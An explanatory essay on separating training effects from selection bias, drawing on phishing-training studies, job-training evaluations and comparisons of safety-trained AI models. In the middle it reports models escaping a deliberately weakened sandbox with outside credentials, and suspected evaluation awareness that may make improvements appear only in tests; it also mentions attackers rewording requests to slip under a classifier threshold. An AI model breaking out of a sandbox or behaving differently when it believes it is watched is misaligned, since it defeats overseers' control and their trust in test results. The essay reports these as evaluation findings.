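# Separating Training Effects from Selection in Comparisons of Trained and Untrained AI Systems or Staff

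## What a gap between trained and untrained groups contains

Employers train staff to spot fraudulent emails, protect patient data and follow safety rules on building sites. Developers train AI language models to refuse dangerous requests. The easiest way to check whether the training worked is to compare people or models that had it with those that did not.

The gap between trained and untrained groups combines the training effect with selection bias. The *training effect* is the difference between how a person or model behaves after training and how they would have behaved without it. *Selection bias* is the part of the gap that would exist even if training did nothing, because the groups already differed. People who sign up for a safety course may have been careful before they enrolled, and a company that spends heavily on safety training may build better models anyway. Statisticians and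 economists developed ways to separate the two mostly for medicines, schooling and job programmes, but the same reasoning applies to staff courses and language models.

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the usual notation in 1923, and Donald Rubin later extended it to studies without random assignment. Each person or model has two *potential outcomes*, Y(1) with training and Y(0) without it. For an employee, Y might be 1 if they click on a fake phishing email next month and 0 if they do not. The training effect for that employee is Y(1) − Y(0).

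No one can observe both outcomes for the same employee. Y(1) occurs if the employer trains the employee, and Y(0) occurs if the employer does not. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986, and *Causal Inference* (2025) describes it as a missing-data problem, with at least one of the two values missing for every unit.

Observing the same person before and after training does not show how that person would have done without it. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates this with a patient whose headache persisted earlier without aspirin and went away later with it. The patient at these two times counts as two units with four potential outcomes, two of which are unobserved. One of those is whether the later headache would have gone away without aspirin.

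*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) notes that identical twins would reveal individual effects if one had the treatment, the other did not, and they differed in no other way. Among people, this is mostly a thought experiment. But a language model is a file, so its developer can copy it, train one copy and leave the other unchanged. Outsiders usually get only the finished version, so they can't observe how the model would have performed without the training, Y(0), just as they can't for a trained employee.

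The notation also assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on whether others had the training, which is doubtful if trained staff warn their colleagues about the latest fake email. It further assumes that "training" means the same thing for everyone who received it, which is doubtful if one department got a two-hour workshop and another a slideshow.

### Splitting the gap

Since individual effects are out of reach, studies work with averages. Write E[Y(1) | trained] for the average of Y(1) in the trained group, and so on. Trained people display their Y(1) and untrained people their Y(0), so a study observes

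observed gap = E[Y(1) | trained] − E[Y(0) | untrained]

Now subtract and add back a quantity that no one can observe, E[Y(0) | trained], the average outcome the trained group would have had without training:

observed gap = (E[Y(1) | trained] − E[Y(0) | trained]) + (E[Y(0) | trained] − E[Y(0) | untrained])

The first bracket is the *effect on the trained*, the average training effect among those who in fact received training. The second is selection bias. So

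observed gap = effect on the trained + selection bias

The equation is arithmetic, so it holds however the groups were formed. But the data supply only the gap, and the equation has two unknowns: the effect of training and the difference that would have existed without it. A gap of zero could mean that training did nothing for a typical group, or that it helped a group that was unusually weak to begin with.

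The textbook chapter *The Experimental Ideal* gives an example from a 2005 US health survey. On a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), the 7,774 people who had spent a night in hospital during the past year rated their health at 2.79 on average, compared with 2.07 for the 90,049 who had not. This gap more likely reflects worse health before admission than harm done by hospitals, and such a bias can be large enough to hide a real benefit. The large sample makes the estimate of the gap more precise, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from hospital care and how much from prior health.

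Comparisons of AI systems can mislead in the same way. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) discusses routers, programs that send each query to one of several language models. If a router sends the harder queries to the larger model, that model can look worse than the smaller one in the router's logs.

### A worked example: training whoever clicks

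Many organisations send their staff fake phishing emails and record who falls for them. In *embedded training*, which *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) counts among the most widespread forms of phishing training, an employee who clicks on the link is immediately shown training material. Clicking is the *assignment mechanism*, the process that determines who gets trained, so the trained employees are the ones we would expect to click again.

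Take a company with 4,000 staff. Half are careful and click on 5% of fake phishing emails; half are careless and click on 25%. In month 1 everyone gets one email, and whoever clicks gets trained. That makes 100 careful people and 500 careless ones. In month 2 everyone gets another email. Suppose the training is worthless, so that everybody keeps their old click rate:

| Group | Careful | Careless | Clicks in month 2 | Click rate |
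|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (clicked in month 1) | 100 | 500 | 5 + 125 = 130 | 21.7% |
| Untrained | 1,900 | 1,500 | 95 + 375 = 470 | 13.8% |

The trained staff click 7.8 points more often. This whole gap is selection bias, because the training effect is zero by construction. But a manager reading the log would think the training had done harm.

Now let the training work, and cut everyone's click rate by 3 points. The trained group drops to 18.7%, still about 4.8 points above the untrained (−3 + 7.8). The programme helps and the comparison has the wrong sign. To merely draw level, training would have to remove 7.8 of the clickers' 21.7 points, more than a third of their clicking. (Comparing the clickers with their own month 1, when by definition all of them clicked, errs the other way, through regression to the mean.)

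The example uses two types of people for simplicity, but any spread in click rates produces some bias. If each person has a steady click rate, and one click does not alter the next, the bias equals the variance of click rates across staff divided by m(1 − m), where m is the average click rate. Here that is 0.01 / 0.1275, or 7.8 points. Click rates do vary in real workforces. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed 14,733 employees for 15 months and sent each up to eight simulated phishing emails. About 32% clicked at least once, and a small number did so repeatedly.

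The raw numbers from a real programme are close to the invented ones. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 campaigns that a large US university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. People clicked on the next email 20.04% of the time after a click, which took them to the training page, and 9.25% of the time after no click. The click rate was therefore 10.8 points higher after training.

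After adjusting for past behaviour and for stable differences between employees, Hydari and colleagues estimate that the earlier episode caused between 1.4 and 7.1 points of the repeat clicking. Selection would then account for between a third and nearly nine-tenths of the raw gap. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects who the employees are, which fits an effect near 1.4 points better than one near 7.1.

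The remaining gap is still positive, and the paper suggests that a harmless mistake may embolden people. But everyone who clicked also got the training page, so the estimate covers the click and the page together. The effect of the page alone could be different.

### The effect on the trained and the average effect

In the example above, training helped everyone equally. Suppose instead that it does nothing for careful staff and takes careless staff from 25% to 19%. Averaged over all 4,000 people, the effect is −3 points, as before. But five-sixths of the trained group are careless, so the effect on the trained is −5 points. Training the 3,400 untrained staff would have had an effect of about −2.6 points. Weighted by group size, these two effects average to −3 (15% of −5 plus 85% of −2.6). The observed gap is −5 + 7.8, or about +2.8.

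Anyone who wants the average effect over everyone therefore faces a second source of bias. The review article *Estimation of Causal Effects* distinguishes the two: the groups may differ even without treatment, and they may respond to it differently. Removing selection bias from the phishing comparison would leave −5, which is the right answer for a company deciding whether to keep its current programme but overstates the benefit of extending it to all staff.

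The two effects can have opposite signs. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates 500 patients and a treatment that harms them on average. Higher outcomes are better, and the average effect is about −0.5. A "perfect doctor" knows each patient's individual effect and treats only those the treatment will not hurt. The treated patients then average 2.17 higher than the untreated. From the book's formulas, one can calculate that the gap in a very large sample would be about 2.29, of which 0.64 is a true benefit to the treated and 1.65 is selection bias, because the simulated patients who gain most would also have done best untreated. When a "clueless doctor" instead flips a coin to decide whether to give each of the same patients the same treatment, the gap is −0.55, close to the true average effect.

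### What counts as an untrained model

"Untrained" staff are the people who did not take the course. The term needs a more careful definition for language models, because every language model is a product of training.

Developers build an AI model in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *pre-training*, the model processes an enormous body of text and other material over weeks or months, while the developer's algorithms adjust its internal numbers, called weights. This produces a *base model*, which is good at continuing text but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may produce more questions instead of an answer.

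*Post-training* turns a pretrained model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen datasets, such as examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Here, *safety training* means the part of post-training aimed at reducing harmful behaviour.

*Represented but misread* (2026) compares finished models with their own base models, covering six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (weights). For three of them, the developers had also released *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved after each stage of post-training, so the researchers could follow the changes step by step. One of those base models, OLMo 3 7B, has three separate lines of post-training: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies reinforcement learning without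 supervised fine-tuning first.

Comparing a model with its own base model removes much of the selection bias, because both have the same size and pre-training data. But the gap between them reflects all of post-training, which includes teaching the model to follow instructions as well as safety training.

A closer counterpart is a model with the same base and the same post-training except for the safety step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on similar models, "helpful-only" snapshots with safeguards and harmlessness training removed. The tests also included snapshots that had undergone broad safety training.

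Even the base model may already reflect safety work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such work at two stages. The developers filtered sexual content and personal data out of the pre-training text. Later they trained a second model from the pre-trained checkpoint on safety data alone, then merged its behaviour with that of a more general model through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Comparing Beam with its own base would miss any effect of the filtering. Beam is not an isolated case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports emerging evidence that careful engineering of pre-training data can build strong safeguards into a system.

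Later training also makes it harder to tell trained models from untrained ones. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests its models at three points: straight after pre-training, after instruction tuning that includes some examples of refusals, and after a further round of ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics. It includes the last round because earlier work found that harmless-looking fine-tuning can erode safe behaviour. A model that had safety training may therefore have lost part of the effect before it is tested. Distillation creates the opposite problem, because a model whose developer did no safety training may still have learned from the outputs of one that had it, much as an untrained employee picks up habits from trained colleagues.

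How close outsiders can get to the right comparison depends on what developers publish. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) distinguishes proprietary models, whose makers decide what to reveal, from open-weight models, which anyone can download, and from the few projects that also release data, code and checkpoints. Without a matching untrained version, researchers often compare different developers' models instead. The selection bias then includes every other difference between those models, including their size, their data and the skill of the people who built them.

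Researchers can deal with this bias in three broad ways. They can measure behaviour before training as well as after, to reveal differences that already existed. They can compare the trained group with untrained people or models that resemble it in the traits that affect the outcome and were fixed before training began. Or they can assign training at random, as a phishing trial at UC San Diego did, so that the two groups differ in average Y(0) only by chance, even when some of the traits that affect it were never measured.

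## How people and models come to be trained

The size and direction of selection bias depend on how people or models come to be trained. In the phishing example, a click triggered the training, so useless training looked harmful. Other ways of assigning training make useless training look good, and some leave no untrained group.

### Volunteers, referrals and mandates

When staff choose whether to take a course, the careful ones are more likely to enrol, which makes the course look more effective than it is. Organisations also choose how much training to provide. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, mention a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which more time spent on security training was associated with fewer security incidents. But an organisation that gives its staff a lot of security training probably also buys better email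 filters and updates its software sooner.

Selection can also occur when training is assigned, because people choose whether to complete it. Ho and colleagues analysed eight months of fake phishing emails at UC San Diego Health, where a click took most staff to a training page. Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and fewer than 24% of users completed the material. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later fake email. But people who complete such training may be unusually conscientious, and the researchers leave open whether selection explains the difference.

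Bias from volunteering can also make a course look worse than it is. Among 2,000 employees at a US research university, Back and Guerette found that those who had completed awareness training were more likely to click on a phishing link than those who had not. They warned that they had not truly randomised the groups, and that up to six months may have passed between the training and the test. If the course attracted people who worried about their own record, this pattern could appear even if the training did no harm.

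Referral after failure usually makes training look worse than it is, as in the phishing example. The size of the bias depends on how well the failure predicts later behaviour, and one click is a fairly weak predictor. At UC San Diego Health, about 10% of recipients clicked on the typical fake email, but more than 56% of staff clicked at least once during the study, so many of those who avoided any single email clicked on a later one. Referring people only after repeated failures selects a riskier group, which increases the bias.

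When training is mandatory for everyone, there is no untrained group to compare against. UC San Diego Health requires every employee to complete a security awareness course each year, and its personnel system assigns the course again 365 days after completion. Ho and colleagues could therefore only compare employees who had finished the course recently with those who had finished it longer ago. They found no relationship between how recently employees had finished the course and whether they clicked on phishing links.

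This tests only whether the course's effect fades. A course that made people permanently more careful would give the same result as a course that did nothing. But a permanent effect seems unlikely, because earlier studies found that gains on security quizzes disappeared within one to five months. If the annual course had a large effect that faded about that fast, recently trained staff should have clicked less than those trained longer ago. The result therefore counts against the course, though less directly than a comparison with untrained staff would.

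A law can impose a mandate on a whole economy. Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act covers *AI literacy*, the skills and knowledge people need to make informed use of AI systems and be aware of their risks. It applies to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work. The original text required both to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff who deal with AI.

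The EU softened this duty in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new wording. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. According to the amendment, a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

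The duty still covers every provider and deployer, so there is no legally exempt group of them to compare with. Staff who never deal with AI fall outside it, but they do different jobs. The amount of training can vary, but comparisons based on it may be biased in either direction. Enthusiastic firms may offer more than the minimum, which would make training look better than it is in a comparison between firms. Within a firm, however, employers must by law take account of what staff already know. If the least knowledgeable get the most training, a comparison between colleagues would make training look worse than it is.

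### What decides how much safety training a model gets

The developer of an AI model decides what training it gets, and usually much else about it. Developers that invest heavily in safety training probably take more care elsewhere too, which makes the training look more effective than it is. A large budget pays for bigger models as well as more safety training, and the direction of the resulting bias depends on which outcome is measured. A bigger model may be better at recognising a disguised harmful request, but it may also give an attacker more useful help when it fails to refuse.

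Every model built on a base model inherits some of its strengths and faults. If a developer gives extra safety training to models with an unusually well-behaved base, the base's good behavior will look like an effect of the training. Ten trained models built on two bases also provide much less independent evidence than ten unrelated ones.

Release date confounds comparisons between models because newer models tend to be better in many ways at once. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on a test in which the AI developer Anthropic put models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and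 Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

Better safety training may explain much of this drop, which took about five months, but the versions also differ in capability and in the rest of their training. Suspicion of being evaluated also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of earlier Claude models, so some of the improvement might appear only in tests.

A developer's policy of safety-training every model it releases can also work like a universal mandate. Developers then choose which finished models to release, which adds further selection after training.

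### When the most dangerous models get the strictest safeguards

Doctors tend to give a strong drug to the patients who need it most. Those patients are also the most likely to die, so the drug can appear to kill people. Medical researchers call this *confounding by indication*, where an indication is the reason for prescribing a treatment.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 severely ill patients, of whom 20% would die without a drug, and 1,000 mildly ill patients, of whom 4% would. The drug prevents a quarter of the deaths in both groups. Doctors give it to 900 of the severely ill and 100 of the mildly ill. Of the 1,000 patients who take the drug, 138 die. Of the 1,000 who do not, 56 die. The same pattern arises when a company sends the employees who click on the most phishing links to a training course. Afterwards, they can still click more often than untrained employees, even if the course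 helped them.

The same pattern appears in AI, because developers put their strictest safeguards on the models they consider most dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says the company added safeguards because the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry are advanced enough to be misused for wide-reaching cyberattacks or bioweapons. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Less than three months before that launch, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

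The AI models with the strictest safeguards might well have contributed to the largest number of serious cyberattacks, because weaker models are little help to a serious attacker. Someone who ignored capability could conclude that safeguards backfire.

Comparing two versions of one model avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and is open to all users. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations have to apply to use it.

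These safeguards are different from safety training, which changes the model itself. Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, programs that flag risky requests. An older model, Opus 4.8, usually answers flagged cybersecurity requests in Fable's place, and Opus 5 usually answers flagged biology requests. So comparing the pair could show what the safeguards do, but it would show little about the effect of training.

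Comparing incidents involving Mythos and Fable would mix the effect of their safeguards with differences between their users. Most organisations with access to Mythos have gone through one of Anthropic's verification programmes, although Help Net Security notes that Enterprise customers can also use it through a code-scanning product without joining the cybersecurity programme. Few verified security firms are likely to be criminals. If Mythos led to fewer malicious attacks than Fable for this reason, its looser safeguards would look harmless.

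The bias could also go the other way. Security firms routinely probe software for weaknesses, so a count of accidental damage or suspicious activity might be much higher for Mythos. The safeguards also affect who uses each model, because Anthropic invites teams whose legitimate work they disrupt to apply for adjusted safeguards. Some of the people doing the riskiest legitimate work therefore move from Fable to Mythos.

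Benchmarks largely remove the difference between users by giving both versions the same tasks. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on. The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly on that kind of work. To measure how much harm they prevent, researchers would need similar users on both versions, for instance by holding a lottery among eligible applicants.

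### Using a known rule

A rule for deciding who gets trained can create selection bias, but it can also help researchers remove it. If everyone with at least five clicks gets trained, researchers know what determined who was trained. When they do not know why some people got training and others did not, they have to guess which traits mattered, for instance to estimate each person's chance of training (the propensity score).

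In 1960, the psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell studied the effects of merit awards on students using *regression discontinuity*, a method that compares people just above a cut-off with people just below it. A student who narrowly wins an award is probably much like one who narrowly misses it.

Suppose an employer trains everyone whose score X is at or above a cut-off c. The analysis goes as follows:

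1. Plot the average outcome Y, such as the later click rate, against the score.
2. Fit a line or gentle curve to the untrained people below the cut-off, and another to the trained people above it.
3. Extend both to the cut-off and measure the vertical gap between them.

In the notation of potential outcomes, this gap estimates

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = c]

which is the average training effect for people whose score is exactly c. Researchers also have to decide how far from the cut-off to look. A wider range includes more people and makes the estimate steadier, but it relies more heavily on having drawn the right line.

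The method assumes that average outcomes would change smoothly with the score across the cut-off if nobody were trained, and also if everyone were. People can break this assumption if they control their scores precisely. An employee who knows that a fifth click means a day of training might become very careful after the fourth, so those who reach five would tend to be less motivated. Researchers therefore check whether unusually many people score just to one side of the cut-off, and whether traits fixed before training, such as age or job, change abruptly there.

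The comparison also requires that nothing else affecting the outcome changes at the cut-off. If the fifth click also triggers a letter to the employee's manager, the gap measures the combined effect of the training and the letter. Some people may skip the training or get it despite scoring below the cut-off. Researchers can then divide the jump in the outcome by the jump in the share of people trained. Under some further assumptions, this gives the effect on those whose training depended on the cut-off.

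Take the invented company from earlier, with 4,000 staff, half of whom click on 5% of fake emails and half on 25%. This time it sends everyone 15 emails, trains those who click on five or more, and then tests everyone again. On average, about 628 people get trained. Gaps are in percentage points, calculated before rounding:

| Comparison | Trained click rate if training is worthless | Untrained click rate | Gap if training is worthless | Gap if training cuts clicking by 3 points |
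|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trained and all untrained staff | 25.0% | 13.1% | +11.8 | +8.8 |
| Staff with five clicks and staff with four | 24.9% | 24.6% | +0.4 | −2.6 |

The bias in the full comparison is larger than the 7.8 points when one click was enough, because five clicks are a more reliable sign of carelessness than one. The bias almost disappears near the cut-off, since nearly everyone with four or five clicks is careless. A small difference remains because clicks come in whole numbers.

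The sample would be smaller, with about 460 people at four clicks and 331 at five. If the company tested each of them with five more emails, the margin of error on the gap would be roughly 2.7 points, so the company could easily miss even a real three-point benefit.

### The repeat clickers

Gordon and colleagues studied a US healthcare system that assigned training to employees who repeatedly clicked on simulated phishing emails. Of the 5,416 employees who received all 20 simulated campaigns, 772 clicked on at least five emails and were labelled offenders. According to Ho and colleagues, these employees got a separate email requiring them to take intensive offline training. The programme began after the 15th campaign, and over the next five the trained employees still clicked more often than their colleagues.

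Gordon and colleagues concluded that the training had no substantial impact on click rates. That may be right, but the trained group's higher click rate is not good evidence for it, because the rule selected people who would probably have kept clicking more than others without any training. In the invented company, trained staff have a click rate 8.8 points higher even when the training works. In the real study, click rates fell in every group over the 20 campaigns, so a fall among the repeat clickers would not show that the course helped.

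A comparison at the cut-off would be more informative. Researchers could compare the next five results of employees who had clicked five times by the end of the 15th campaign with those of employees who had clicked four times. They could use the other click counts to estimate how much difference one extra click normally makes. If the training worked, employees who reached five clicks should later click less often than that estimate predicts.

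This comparison would still measure the combined effect of the course and everything that came with it, including the email ordering people to take it. It would also require records of who completed the training, and of whether employees with four clicks were later sent on it after a fifth. There might be too few employees near the cut-off to detect a modest benefit.

Even a precise answer would apply only to people with about five clicks. Someone who had clicked on a dozen emails might respond differently, and the many employees with two or three clicks might too. The response of this last group matters if the employer wants to widen the programme. About 65% of the employees clicked at least twice over the 20 campaigns.

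Regression discontinuity is harder to use for AI models because there are few frontier models and developers do not always decide on safeguards by a fixed numerical rule. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on a new model's risks and then relies on "vibes" to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold.

Individual requests are more promising because there are so many of them. Frauen and colleagues call the logs of AI systems "policy-induced" because a past policy, rather than chance, typically decided how the system handled each case. If a classifier gives every request a risk score and reroutes those above a fixed threshold, the developer knows that policy exactly. The developer could then compare answers to requests just above and just below the threshold to see how much rerouting reduces dangerous help.

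Attackers could spoil the comparison by rewording requests until they just pass. The result would also apply only to borderline requests, many of them probably harmless, and not to the plainly dangerous ones the safeguards are mainly meant to stop.

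## Measuring before training as well as after

A *baseline measure* records the outcome, or something close to it, before training starts. The simplest way to use one is to compare the same people before and after training. For example, an employer trains the staff, sees the click rate fall and credits the training. Lasting differences between trained and untrained people cannot distort this comparison, because it includes only trained people. But the change equals the training effect only if the outcome would have stayed the same without the training.

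### What changes without any training

In the invented company with 4,000 staff, the 600 people who clicked in month 1 got worthless training, and their click rate fell from 100% to 21.7% a month later. In a before-after comparison, the training appears to have lowered their click rate by 78.3 points. Over the same month, the rate among the 3,400 untrained people rose from 0% to 13.8%, and the rate for the whole company stayed at 15%.

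Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. An extreme result is usually part luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next measurement. The remedy is a baseline that was not used to choose who got trained. If the company had also sent an email in month 0, about 21.7% of the 600 would have clicked on it, and comparing months 0 and 2 would have correctly shown no effect.

The test can also change between the two measurements. At UC San Diego Health, Ho and colleagues found that 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake email about an Outlook password and 30.8% on one about vacation policy. An employer who sent the vacation email before a course and the password email after it could see clicking fall by 29 percentage points even if the course did nothing. Two earlier studies reported that staff clicked less over successive fake emails, but Ho and colleagues point out that neither had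 a true untrained group to show whether the later emails were just easier to spot.

Economists took decades to work through a version of this problem in job training. Ashenfelter and Card (1984), in *Using the Longitudinal Structure of Earnings*, studied 3,072 men who entered a US federal training programme for unemployed and low-income workers in 1976. In 1967 dollars, the men's average earnings fell from $2,785 in 1974 to $1,898 in 1975, then reached $3,052 by 1978. The 1978 figure is 61% higher than the 1975 figure but less than 10% higher than the 1974 figure.

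Orley Ashenfelter had documented the same fall in earnings among trainees of the 1960s, and economists now call it *Ashenfelter's dip*. It is unsurprising because programme staff had instructions to enrol people who had recently struggled in the labour market, and those people were probably the keenest to join. Some of them were having only temporary difficulties. *Labour by Design* (2022) explains that part of the later rise may therefore be a return to their usual earnings.

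### Difference-in-differences

An untrained group can show how much would have changed anyway. Write B for the baseline measure and Y for the later outcome, with Y(1) and Y(0) as before. The change in the trained group is

E[Y(1) | trained] − E[B | trained] = effect on the trained + (E[Y(0) | trained] − E[B | trained])

The last bracket is the change that the trained group would have gone through without training. Nobody can observe it, but the untrained group's change is there in the data. The *parallel trends* assumption sets the two equal:

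E[Y(0) | trained] − E[B | trained] = E[Y(0) | untrained] − E[B | untrained]

Substituting the untrained group's change for the missing one gives the *difference-in-differences* estimate:

effect on the trained = change in the trained group − change in the untrained group

The two groups can start at different levels. The assumption is equivalent to selection bias at follow-up being equal to the baseline gap, so subtracting that gap removes the bias.

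The month 1 click is a bad baseline for this purpose. The trained group's click rate fell by 78.3 points while the untrained group's rose by 13.8, so useless training would appear to cut clicking by about 92 points. Adding a comparison group made the error worse because regression to the mean moved their click rates in opposite directions.

With several years of data, researchers can check whether different baselines give the same answer. Ashenfelter and Card did this with a comparison group from a national survey, resampled so that its ages matched the trainees'. All figures are average yearly earnings in 1967 dollars:

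| Year | Trainees | Comparison group | Gap | Estimated effect on 1978 earnings, with this year as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2,102 | 3,178 | −1,076 | −1,111 |
| 1971 | 2,180 | 3,401 | −1,221 | −965 |
| 1972 | 2,621 | 4,078 | −1,457 | −729 |
| 1973 | 2,970 | 4,683 | −1,713 | −473 |
| 1974 | 2,785 | 4,979 | −2,194 | +9 |
| 1975 | 1,898 | 4,869 | −2,971 | +785 |
| 1978 | 3,052 | 5,238 | −2,186 | |

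Depending on the baseline, the programme seems to have lowered each man's earnings by $1,111 a year or raised them by $785. The six estimates would have been about the same if trends had been parallel. The gap doubled between 1970 and 1974, before any of these men enrolled, so estimates from the early baselines are probably too low. The 1975 baseline falls in the dip, so its estimate is probably too high.

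One repair compares earnings in two years equally far from the bad year that led people to enrol, one before it and one after. If the temporary shock disturbed earnings equally in both years, the disturbance cancels. But researchers have to know which year was the bad one. If men enrolled because of their 1976 earnings, the right baseline for 1978 is 1974, and the estimated effect of training is $9. If they enrolled because of their 1975 earnings, the baseline is 1972 and the estimate is −$729. Ashenfelter and Card then fitted fuller models of earnings, and their estimates for men still ran from −$1,160 to +$747. Their estimates for women were always positive, between about $300 and $700, so the method could support a conclusion about women but hardly any about men.

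Later work explains why such repairs often fail. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, worked out the conditions that the selection process must meet for parallel trends to hold. *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (2026) draws on this research and notes that the assumption fails when enrolment depends on both lasting traits and past outcomes. Comparing only people with the same earnings in the previous year does not solve the problem. Someone who normally earns little and someone having an unusually bad year can earn the same that year, but only the second person's earnings are likely to recover.

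*The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation* (Heckman and Smith, 1999) used data from a large experiment to show what people who chose job training would have earned without it. Neither before-after comparisons nor conventional difference-in-differences gave credible estimates of the training's effect. Changes in whether people were employed, unemployed or out of the labour force explained enrolment better than changes in earnings did, so even a long record of earnings left much of the selection unexplained.

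Training can affect the baseline before it starts, so difference-in-differences also assumes that it doesn't (*no anticipation*). *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) cites evidence that unemployed people who hear about upcoming training leave unemployment more slowly. Their low baseline then makes the training look better than it is. With a phishing course, the bias might go the other way if the announcement makes staff more careful before the baseline test.

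The comparison can also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a new email filter halves click rates in both groups, from 20% to 10% in the trained group and from 10% to 5% in the untrained group. The trained group's rate falls by 5 percentage points more, even though both rates fall by the same proportion.

### Subtracting the baseline or regressing on it

Difference-in-differences subtracts the whole baseline gap. The main alternative is to *regress* the later outcome on the baseline, which means fitting

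Y = a + (effect × trained) + bB

where "trained" is 1 for trained people and 0 for the rest, and b is the slope: how much higher people tend to score later for each extra point at baseline. With bars for group averages and subscripts T and U for trained and untrained, the two estimates are

subtracting: (Ȳ_T − Ȳ_U) − (B̄_T − B̄_U)

regressing: (Ȳ_T − Ȳ_U) − b(B̄_T − B̄_U)

Ding and Li (2019), in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment*, point out that the two methods differ only in b, the number by which the gap between the groups before training is multiplied before it is subtracted from the gap afterwards. Difference-in-differences sets b to 1, while lagged-dependent-variable adjustment estimates it from the data. The methods agree if the estimated b is 1 or if the groups start with the same average score, as they roughly do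 after random assignment.

When the trained and untrained groups start with different average scores, two ways of adjusting for that difference can give opposite answers about whether training helps. One subtracts the whole starting difference from the final difference. The other uses regression and subtracts only b times the starting difference, where b is the slope of final scores on starting scores within the groups. Suppose staff on a remedial safety course go from an average of 40 to 48 on a quiz, while untrained staff average 60 both times, and b is 0.5. Subtracting gives an estimated training effect of (48 − 60) − (40 − 60) = +8 points, while regression gives (48 − 60) − 0.5 × (40 − 60) = −2 points.

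The right answer depends on why the trained group started lower. If it came from a department whose staff consistently know less, its score would probably have stayed at 40 without the course, so the course added 8 points. If the employer instead picked people only because they had scored badly, half of their gap below the average would tend to disappear by the next quiz. They would have reached 50 without the course, so it lowered their score by 2 points.

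Regressing on the baseline therefore needs a different assumption from parallel trends: among people with the same baseline, those who get trained would have done as well without training as those who don't. Statisticians call this *ignorability*. The regression also needs trained and untrained people with similar baselines. The month 1 click can't serve as the baseline here either, because everyone who clicked got trained and nobody else did.

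This disagreement is known as *Lord's paradox*, after Frederic Lord, who published it in 1967. He imagined a university weighing its students in September and again in June. The boys' average weight was the same both times, and so was the girls'. One statistician compared the average changes and found no difference between boys and girls. Another adjusted for starting weight and found that boys had gained significantly more than girls.

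Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023) simulated this case in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, with a 12 kg gap between the sexes at the start and end and a true effect of 6 kg for students of the same starting weight. Subtracting starting weight from final weight gave an effect of 0 kg, while adjusting for starting weight in a regression gave 6 kg. They argue that subtracting is unreliable whenever the baseline influences who gets treated or the treatment influences the baseline, and that it is best reserved for natural experiments.

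Their simulation also shows how regressing can go wrong. With realistic errors in the starting weight, the estimate rose to 7.8 kg, because a noisy baseline predicts the final weight less well. On their numbers, this flattens the slope from 0.5 to about 0.35. Averaging two measurements of the starting weight lowered the estimate to 7.0 kg. When physical activity also affected weight at both times, regressing on a perfectly measured baseline gave only 2.4 kg. Other statisticians prefer subtracting for groups that existed before the study, such as departments or schools, where lasting differences are likely.

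An evaluator who does not know which assumption holds can report both estimates. Ding and Li show that if either assumption is correct, the two estimates bound the true effect, provided that b is below 1 and one group's baselines are generally lower. For the remedial course, the bounds are −2 and +8. If neither assumption is correct, the effect could lie outside these bounds. When poor results led to the referral, I would trust regressing on several earlier measurements more than subtracting the one that triggered it.

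### Checkpoints as the before and after

Some of these problems do not arise with language models. A saved checkpoint does not change, so a developer can test the versions from before and after training on the same day, with the same questions. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) applies this approach to 235 fine-tuned models, subtracting each base model's safety score from the fine-tuned model's score so that different starting scores do not distort the comparison.

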